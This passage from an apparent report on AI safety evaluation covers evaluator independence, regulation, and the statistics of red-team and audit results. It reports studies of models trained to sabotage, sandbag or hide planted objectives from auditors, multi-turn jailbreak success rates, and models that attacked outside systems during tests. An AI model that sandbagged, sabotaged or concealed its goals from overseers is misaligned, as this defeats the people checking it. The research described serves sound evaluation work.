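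Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and has set different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published agreements largely support the criticism. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled seeing outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, since Altman had already promised employee-like access.

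Some of this criticism doesn't apply to METR's alignment assessment, because METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the agreed training run. But the published terms for the four organisations don't give any evaluator the power to delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Transluce hopes to study in early 2027 how OpenAI uses test results in its release decisions, which would tell the public more about those decisions than another list of jailbreaks.

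### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives public authorities the strongest powers of these arrangements. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. They may do the testing themselves. A voluntary code of practice adds independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one.

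Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand a developer's documents. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can ask for access to the source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are requests under the Act, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

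Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, but they must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model meets the systemic-risk condition. The Commission can then question them. Whether this protects the public depends on how fast the Commission acts and whether the developer can still withdraw the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties for missing or false reports. The developer does the testing, and the state learns mainly what the developer discloses. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

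California legislators have proposed ways to develop a profession of outside assessors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. The certifying body would have seen the evidence, but developers could have released systems without seeking certification. The legal defence would have given companies a reason to seek outside review, although a lenient certifier could have shielded them from lawsuits by people they harmed.

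AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have required auditors to register with the state before carrying out certain audits and given the public a way to report misconduct. The two bills complement each other, since a certificate is worth little if nobody checks the auditors who issue it. AB 1405 would not have given the auditors or the state power to stop a release.

States can also take AI companies to court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can reveal internal documents and change a company's behaviour, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

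### Whether an invited evaluator can be independent

A company that chooses its evaluators can avoid the ones likely to embarrass it. Payment is another source of pressure, and Transluce has refused payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access still has a reason to soften its criticism, and Transluce needs OpenAI's cooperation for the larger study it hopes to do in 2027.

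Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with the consultancy Accenture is in tension with the spirit of these criteria. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has some interest in those businesses continuing to trust AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

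A public body could collect a fee from every large developer and assign the evaluators itself. Evaluators could then publish bad news without worrying about losing the next contract. Until something like this exists, the best defence of invited evaluators is that they find problems. METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI for access and still uncovered serious flaws in its monitoring. Invited reviews can therefore be useful, but a favourable report from an invited evaluator deserves more caution than an unfavourable one.

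### Secrets, expertise and delay

Developers object that published findings can help attackers. This is a fair concern about a working jailbreak, especially one that also works on other companies' models. In September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer security has long worked similarly. CSET considers public disclosure essential to secure software but accepts that test details can be sensitive.

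Any delay in publication needs a deadline, or the company can extend it indefinitely. Separating dangerous information from trade secrets also helps. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of commercial information, though Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. That same information can also be important for judging a model's risks. A regulator could read the full report in confidence while the public got a shorter version without the trade secrets.

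Governments may lack the people to make good use of such a report. Albergotti points out that the private sector has much more knowledge of AI safety. Even specialists can struggle to analyze everything they are given. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

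The UK AI Security Institute's work suggests that governments can recruit capable testers. Its staff had the skill to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, but they did not get to properly test the final version. More expertise would not have solved that problem, but a legal right to examine the version on sale might have. The Institute has no power to block a release, and skill at testing does not necessarily make someone a good regulator, who must also decide how much risk is too much and defend that decision to the public.

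The last objection is that review causes delay. Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the June order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. Suppose a new system would prevent 10 serious medication errors a month across a group of hospitals. During a one-month review, those 10 errors would still happen. If the review has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cause 400 errors, it prevents 20 on average and is worth the wait. If the chance is only 1%, it prevents 4 on average and does more harm than good.

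The authority can reduce delays by reviewing only the most capable models and starting during development, so that most of the work is complete before the planned release. The law would still have to specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. If the authority is understaffed, automatic release would offer little protection, while making the developer wait could keep a useful system from patients for months. A legislature that wants public control over release therefore has to pay for enough competent reviewers or accept one of those failures.

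## How much a clean test result shows

A company, hospital or public authority deciding whether to release an AI system will sometimes have to rely on a clean result, meaning a test in which nobody observed harmful behaviour. How much such a result shows can partly be calculated from how many trials the testers ran, how rare the harm is, and how likely an unsafe system was to pass the same test.

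Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and expects staff and patients to use it a million times a month. A harmful answer is one that could lead someone to give or take a dangerous dose. The supplier has asked the assistant 520 test questions and received no harmful answers.

### What 520 clean trials rule out

Let *p* be the harm rate, the share of uses in which the assistant gives a harmful answer. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, each answer has a 0.999 chance of being harmless. The chance that two answers are both harmless is 0.999 × 0.999 if they are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of the other. For *n* independent answers, the chance that all are harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

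If an assistant gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that it gives none in the supplier's 520 trials is 0.999^520, or 59%. The same assistant would give 1,000 harmful answers a month. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a clean result is 95%, and at 1 in 100 it is only 0.5%.

The hospital doesn't know *p*, but it can work out which harm rate would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^520 equal to 0.05 and taking the 520th root of both sides gives 1 − *p* = 0.9943, so *p* is about 0.57%, or 1 in 174. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate the chance of a clean result would have been below 5%.

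The 0.57% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate may be far below it. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the hospital knew about the assistant before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

Dividing 3 by *n*, the number of clean trials, gives nearly the same bound. This shortcut, called the rule of three, works because (1 − *p*)^*n* is very close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small, and *e*^(−3) is about 0.05. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this arithmetic to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who described it for medical researchers in 1983.

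| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful answers a month at that rate | Chance of this clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 5,700 | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 1,400 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 | under 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 30 | practically zero |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 | practically zero |

The supplier would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one harmful answer a month. The hospital uses the system that many times in three months.

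### How a smaller first stage limits the harm

The hospital could start with a few wards that use the assistant 10,000 times in the first month. The bound of 0.57% then allows for 57 harmful answers instead of 5,700. If pharmacists check all 10,000 answers and find nothing harmful, the hospital has 10,520 clean trials, and the bound falls to about 285 per million uses. In a second stage of 100,000 uses, that bound allows for about 28 harmful answers. If that stage is clean too, the bound for a full month of a million uses is about 27 harmful answers.

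After *n* clean trials, a stage of *N* uses could produce about 3*N*/*n* harmful answers. That is about 30 if the stage is ten times as large as all the clean trials before it, and about 6 if it is twice as large. The hospital still has to decide whether it could tolerate 30 or 6 harmful answers.

If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the first stage of 10,000 uses will produce about ten harmful answers, whereas a full release would produce about a thousand in its first month. The hospital will almost certainly find at least one during the first stage, but only if somebody checks the answers. Unchecked uses don't count as clean trials, even if nobody complains. The count must also restart if the supplier changes the model.

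### Why 520 questions may be worth fewer than 520 trials

Suppose the supplier wrote 21 templates and produced about 25 questions from each by changing the medicine or the patient's age. An assistant that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too, so the trials are not independent. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per template and *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes within a template are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 questions per template and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 520 questions give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound rises to about 2%, or nearly 20,000 harmful answers a month. The correction is rough, but such clustering always makes a clean result less informative.

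Scoring errors also raise the bound. The automated judges in FAR.AI's comparison of four models missed 23.6% of successful attacks. If the supplier's scoring software misses harmful answers at the same rate, the bound for 520 independent trials rises from 0.57% to 0.75%.

Developers often publish too little for a reader to make these corrections. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early chat model. Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that 4 prompts had produced at least one response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can't work out from the published figures what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

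All of these bounds also assume that the test questions resemble the ones people will really ask.

### How far a clean result should change an opinion

An upper bound describes what is still possible after a test. How much more confident the hospital should be depends on how well the result fits each of two competing explanations, which the bound doesn't measure.

Suppose the hospital would call the assistant unsafe at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and safe at 1 in 2,000. An unsafe assistant has a 59.4% chance of getting through 520 questions cleanly, and a safe one has a 77.1% chance. The likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second, or 0.77. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence that the system is safe.

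Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the test gives the odds after it. If the hospital thought the assistant was as likely to be unsafe as safe, the odds that it was unsafe were 1 to 1 before the test and are now 0.77 to 1. The 520 clean answers have lowered the probability that the assistant is unsafe only slightly, from 50% to about 44%.

The same 520 answers are much stronger evidence about a common harm. If an unsafe assistant gives a harmful answer 1 time in 100 and a safe one does so 1 time in 200, the likelihood ratio is 0.073, and the probability that the assistant is unsafe drops from 50% to about 7%. Kaur uses this contrast to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. The benchmarks can be good evidence about frequent harms even though they are weak evidence about rare ones.

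When harm is rare, a single harmful answer can be much stronger evidence than a clean result. If an unsafe assistant gives a harmful answer in 1 of 10,000 trials and a safe one does so half as often, one harmful answer in 520 trials nearly doubles the odds that the assistant is unsafe, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%. Kaur calculates that the clean result becomes the stronger evidence once the unsafe rate exceeds about 1.3 in 1,000. That is correct, but it could mislead at higher rates, where a single harmful answer can be evidence of safety. At a rate of 1 in 100, an unsafe assistant would give about five harmful answers in 520 trials, so getting only one suggests that the assistant is safe. That one answer still proves that the assistant can give a harmful answer, however many clean trials there are.

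### Why one good campaign can outweigh thousands of prompts

A fixed list of questions is a slow way to look for rare failures. A red team can follow up on anything suspicious, so a clean result from one may be stronger evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on *q1*, the chance that the team elicits harm from an unsafe system, and *q0*, the chance that it does so from a safe one. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is (1 − *q1*)/(1 − *q0*).

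Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where one bit is enough to halve or double the odds. The number of bits from one clean trial is the procedure's discrimination:

κ = |log2[(1 − *q1*)/(1 − *q0*)]|

The hospital could hire specialists to spend a week trying to get dangerous dosing advice from the assistant. In this example, they would succeed against 90% of unsafe assistants and 10% of safe ones, perhaps using a trick on the safe ones that no patient would ever use. If they fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, κ is 3.17 bits, and the probability that the assistant is unsafe drops from 50% to 10%. A clean answer to a fixed question contributes only 0.0007 bits if the question elicits a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries from an unsafe assistant and once in 2,000 from a safe one. The supplier would need about 4,400 such clean answers to provide as much evidence as the specialists'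 failure.

A team that breaks into almost everything is less useful. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, five clean campaigns provide 2.9 bits of evidence, less than a single clean campaign by the first team. If both figures are 90%, a clean campaign provides no evidence. A client given only a red team's high attack success rate therefore also needs to know how often the team succeeds against safe systems.

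To measure *q1*, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests detect the flaw. If the hospital's specialists would catch only 60% of unsafe assistants, their clean campaign lowers the probability that the assistant is unsafe from 50% to 31%, not to 10%. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arose in training. Measuring *q0* is harder because it requires a system that somebody already has good reason to consider safe.

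A campaign in which a specialist sends a hundred messages is one trial. The messages are not independent, because the specialist chooses each one based on the last reply. If the hospital counted them as a hundred trials, it would multiply one-ninth by itself a hundred times and conclude from a week's work that the assistant was safe beyond doubt. A second trial requires starting again without the first tester's notes, using either a different tester or a fresh random start.

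Separate campaigns can all miss the same flaw. Suppose one dangerous flaw in twenty is of a kind that none of the specialists would think to look for. An unsafe assistant then has at least a 5% chance of passing five campaigns, while a safe one has a 59% chance. Five clean results therefore lower the odds that the assistant is unsafe by a factor of about 12, only slightly more than the factor of 9 from one campaign. If the campaigns were independent, the factor would be 9^5, or 59,049. Reliability engineers found the same problem when separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

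### How much evidence a release requires

The amount of evidence the hospital should want depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe assistant than to hold back a safe one. Let *L* be the ratio of the first harm to the second, so that *L* is 100 if releasing an unsafe assistant is a hundred times as bad.

Releasing the assistant has an expected cost of *L* times the probability that it is unsafe. Holding it back has an expected cost of 1 times the probability that it is safe. Release is the better choice when

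*L* × P(unsafe) ≤ P(safe)

Dividing both sides by *L* and by P(safe) shows that the odds of its being unsafe must be no higher than 1/*L*. Those odds are the odds before the test, *O0*, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The ratio therefore has to be no higher than a threshold, τ:

τ = 1/(*L* × *O0*)

With *L* at 100 and even odds before the test, τ is 0.01. For fixed prompts, the likelihood ratio after *n* clean trials is [(1 − *pu*)/(1 − *ps*)]^*n*, where *pu* is the unsafe harm rate and *ps* the safe one. Taking logarithms gives the number of clean trials needed:

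*n* ≥ log τ / log[(1 − *pu*)/(1 − *ps*)]

Kaur assumes that a safe system causes harm half as often as an unsafe one. With that assumption, the formula Kaur uses gives 915 clean trials for an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. Other assumptions about the safe rate give very different numbers.

| Harm rate of a safe system | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | Unsafe rate 1 in 1,000 | Unsafe rate 1 in 10,000 |
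|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 459 | 4,603 | 46,050 |
| One-tenth of the unsafe rate | 509 | 5,115 | 51,166 |
| Half of the unsafe rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| Nine-tenths of the unsafe rate | 4,562 | 46,008 | 460,474 |

The closer the safe rate is to the unsafe one, the harder it is to tell the two systems apart. Whoever chooses the safe rate has to consider harm to patients as well as statistics. If the hospital treats a rate of 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 as unsafe and half that rate as safe, it would count an assistant that gives 500 dangerous answers a month as safe.

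Requiring no failures at all can also lead to rejecting safe systems. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, a safe assistant gives four or five harmful answers in 9,204 trials on average and has only about a 1% chance of giving none, so the hospital would reject almost every assistant that met its own definition of safe. It would do better to run 30,000 trials and accept up to 15 harmful answers. Fifteen in 30,000 gives the same likelihood ratio of 0.01, and a safe assistant would pass about 57% of the time. Good specialists would be far more efficient. If they were independent, three clean campaigns with the 90% and 10% success rates would meet the threshold, and a safe assistant would pass all three 73% of the time.

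The threshold is also sensitive to *L* and *O0*, which nobody can measure precisely. If the hospital believes only one such assistant in ten is unsafe, the requirement at 1 in 1,000 falls from 9,204 clean trials to about 4,800. A developer that would pay for only a tenth of the harm might set *L* at 10 and stop at 4,602. Honest testers would publish their values for *L* and *O0* before the test, so that others could substitute their own.

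Kaur's paper is a July 2026 preprint from the research lab of APIsec, a security company. Its formulas are standard, as the author acknowledges, and recalculating its main figures gives the same results. But the harm rates are assumptions, and the 90% and 10% success rates are illustrative figures that no one has measured for a real red team.

The paper also assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. Suppose the safe rate is half the unsafe one. Within that limit, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe if the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000. At the hospital, that rate would mean about 14 dangerous answers a month. For rarer harms, Kaur wants developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

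### When attack success rates can be compared

Many red-team results are not clean, and a buyer may then want to choose the system with the lower attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all Microsoft employees, argue that many such comparisons are unsound. They say the figures must measure the same quantity, and each must measure it accurately.

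In one published comparison, an attack that varied a model's settings succeeded 89% of the time and a rival attack 31%, but the researchers took the best of 392 responses to each request for their own method and a single response for the rival. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then asked one of Meta's Llama 2 models the same requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak, at a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, although the two studies used different judges.

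The number of tries in a test should match the threat. A patient usually asks about a dose once, so the hospital should look at the success rate for single tries. Someone trying to extract a recipe for a poison can ask 50 times, so the higher success rate over many tries is more realistic for that threat.

Some test requests are not harmful. One set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the set's ten requests about politics would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy if the model had complied. A model may look dangerous for giving helpful answers to the other nine.

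Errors by an automated judge can make equally safe systems look different. Suppose that attacks on two assistants actually succeed half the time, and that the judge scores 80% of each assistant's answers correctly. For the first assistant, it catches 90% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. A buyer would see a gap of 14 percentage points caused entirely by scoring errors. Developers could reveal the problem by reporting, for each system, how often the judge misses harmful answers and how often it flags harmless ones.

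A small test can also miss a real difference by chance. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a harm rate of 0.5% and one of 1%. With 520 prompts per assistant, they would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

Red teaming that only looks for examples of failure is still useful. If a tester gets the assistant to recommend a fatal dose and can do it again, the hospital has learned something important, even without measuring how often such attempts succeed.

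### Forecasting failures that the test did not produce

A clean test may still contain signs of how close the system came to failing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, so most of the refusals had been likely but not certain.

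Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to predict failures on a larger scale. They estimate the chance that each test question elicits the harmful behaviour if somebody asks it repeatedly. They then measure how this chance rises among the questions most likely to elicit the behaviour and extend the trend to a larger number of questions.

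In an invented example, the hospital's supplier tests 1,000 questions. The worst 1 in 100 have at least a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance of eliciting a harmful answer, and the single worst has a 1 in 1,000 (10^−3) chance. Going from the worst in 100 to the worst in 1,000 therefore shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Jones and colleagues found that the exponent tends to keep shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. It would be 2.25 for 10,000 questions, 1.69 for 100,000 and 1.27 for a million. The worst of a million questions would then have a 10^−1.27, or about 5%, chance of eliciting a harmful answer, although the supplier never saw one in testing. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten worst questions in the test. They justify the method with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values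 in a sample.

Researchers tested the forecasting method on four Anthropic models, using computer-written questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The remaining errors could be huge, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, which is some comfort because low forecasts make a model look safer than it is.

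These results can help a developer decide where to look harder, but they are too imprecise to certify the hospital's assistant. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular forbidden sentence, because measuring every harmful answer would have taken much more computation. The largest simulated deployments were a thousand times the size of the test, so forecasting from 1,000 questions to a million would be at the limit of the range the experiments covered. The method also assumes that users' questions come from the same source as the test questions, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's replies.

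Angell and colleagues estimate the underlying probabilities from fewer answers. They alter a model so that it misbehaves more often, count its harmful answers, and give each one less weight the more the alteration raised its probability. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than repeatedly querying the unaltered model, and 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's parameters, which the hospital would not have.

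Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance of a rare failure through a series of milder ones, using only the ability to send prompts. If a tenth of prompts reach the first of four levels of severity, and a tenth of those at each level reach the next, the chance of reaching the fourth is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. So far they have measured only overlong and repetitive answers, and they warn that their figures are not estimates of how often such answers occur in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) raises the concern that methods of this kind deliberately produce many failures during the test, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

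A good estimate for one question may not hold for the same question worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat safeguards. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. The hospital's supplier could estimate the risk of each of its 520 questions perfectly and still badly misjudge the risk when a patient phrases one of them differently.

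## Whether testing reveals how the system behaves in use

The calculations for the hospital's assistant assumed that testers notice a flaw when it is there, that their questions resemble the ones people will ask, and that the assistant behaves the same in a test as on a ward. Researchers have examined all three assumptions, and each fails often enough to matter.

### Looking for a flaw that somebody planted

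The most direct way to learn what testers miss is to give them a model with a known flaw and not tell them what the flaw is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three did. The result was encouraging, but four attempts on one model are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection, of 56 models, from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a country. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to admit it. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

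The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool, in which another model wrote a wide range of passages for the target to continue. If such an auditor never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would lower the probability that a system is unsafe from 50% to 30% at the higher success rate, but only to 39% at the lower one. Real audits may do worse, since these rates are based on the best of ten guesses, and nobody can score a real audit that way.

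The detection rate also depended heavily on the flaw. Through chat, the investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but identified excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read the results of Petri, an automated tool that tests models in long conversations, it identified the deference 41 times and the concern for animal welfare only 37 times. A developer that reports only an overall detection rate could therefore conceal that its testing often misses the flaw that matters most to a customer.

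Detection also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found up to 87% of behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. It helped much less when models had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that developed a flaw by accident.

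### Human auditors and false alarms

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. Two other experiments included harmless models, with very different results.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in the company's real audits, had two hours to review the results. He correctly identified the three saboteurs and the two harmless models.

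The agent's own reports would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence disappeared when the software averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A developer that publishes only average scores may therefore hold evidence of a serious flaw without knowing it.

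The task was easier than a real audit because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing and Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder search. One team trained two models to sandbag, which means concealing an ability during a test, and gave three honest models harmless oddities that might look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart and could examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 of the five right on average. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team got two right.

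People had designed the models to fool the testers, so a flaw that arises by accident may be easier to find.

### Why developers should publish what their tests miss

Planted flaws can serve as positive controls to measure the testers' detection rate, or sensitivity, which a hospital needs to weigh a clean result. The hospital's supplier could make 20 copies of the assistant, each with a different dosing error, and mix them with 20 unaltered copies. If the testers caught 12 of the altered copies, their detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. The share of unaltered copies they wrongly flagged would be their false-alarm rate. This would cost more than an ordinary red-team exercise, but the supplier could use the results to interpret later tests by the same team.

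Developers rarely report such figures, and many omit even simpler ones. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of harmful results and trials.

Positive controls are limited because testers can plant only flaws that somebody has imagined. In January 2026, Anthropic's auditor correctly sorted all five planted models. That September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of the serious misbehaviour it later found in models that had attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real.

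### Test questions and real questions

Even if testers find every flaw their prompts can reveal, those prompts may differ from what people ask the system in use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations, first by the words in the prompts and then by a language model's numerical representation of their meaning. Higher scores meant greater similarity. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with one another, but only about 0.06 by either method when compared with the real queries. By another measure, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

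The gap is unsurprising, because most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. Kaur points out that the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. The benchmarks could be close to what attackers send, but checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

The hospital, though, needs to know how the assistant behaves in ordinary use. Suppose the supplier's 520 clean questions were all in full sentences, but a tenth of real questions come from nurses using ward shorthand, and the assistant gives a dangerous answer to a tenth of those. The harm rate in use is then 1%, or 10,000 dangerous answers a month, which is above the upper bound of about 5,700 calculated from the 520 clean trials. The arithmetic was correct, but the bound applied only to questions like those in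 the test. More clean results on full-sentence questions would lower the bound, but the bound still wouldn't cover shorthand.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers to test the product that people actually use. A test of the bare model through an API, for example, should not support claims about a consumer chatbot. It also suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests and 100 for complex conversations. If the trials were independent and none showed a failure, those numbers would give upper bounds on the failure rate of about 0.3% and 3%. A sample that satisfies the guidance could therefore be far too small to rule out a rare and serious harm.

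### One question or a conversation

Real users often ask follow-up questions, but many safety tests stop after one. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, attacked 15 commercial models both ways. It sent 30,090 single prompts and held 1,456 longer conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these attack success rates:

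| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

A buyer choosing between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Micro would pick Gemini based on the single-prompt results but Nova based on the conversations. Grok's rate in conversations also fell from 88.3% to 43.5% with its reasoning mode on. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that no public benchmark or model document the researchers reviewed had shown this kind of difference.

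Some of the increase may come from attackers having more chances. The conversations averaged 4.8 prompts each. If each prompt independently had the same chance of working as a single-prompt attack, an attacker would succeed at least once in about 16% of conversations with Claude, which is almost exactly the measured rate. For GPT-5.4, the figure would be 12%, half the measured rate. This calculation is rough because prompts in a conversation build on one another, and it cannot explain why Nova Micro did better in conversations. Cisco held fewer than 100 conversations per model on average, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

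Real attackers get more than one try, so a model's resistance to single prompts in testing is weak evidence of how well it will withstand their attacks.

Anthropic argued similarly in a research post on November 13, 2026. In its example, as Business Standard describes it, a user seems to want help finding a partner for a recently widowed relative but is gradually preparing a romance scam. Each question may look harmless, and the user's purpose becomes clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. It also recommends failing the tested model if any of its answers is inappropriate.

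Counting a conversation as failed if any answer in it is bad makes the scores stricter, so readers need to know which scoring rule a developer used. A model with a 1% chance of giving a bad answer at each turn would fail about 10% of ten-turn conversations if the turns were independent. Its published failure rate would be about ten times as high as if each turn were scored separately, although the model would be no more dangerous.

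### What the score counts as harm

Even when test conversations are realistic, testers still need a way to judge which answers are harmful. Wan and colleagues compared eight automated evaluators, which produced very different attack success rates from the same outputs, although they agreed on most individual answers. Of 1,040 answers from two models, all eight evaluators labelled 918 harmless and 10 harmful. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human reviewer had labelled harmful. A developer could therefore report that its evaluator agreed with another about 90% of the time, even if the two disagreed about most of the harmful answers.

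Evaluators disagree partly about what harm means. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Some evaluators flagged it as violent, while others treated it as a parody that could not mislead anyone. An evaluator that checks whether the model complied with the request will often disagree with one that checks whether the answer could hurt somebody.

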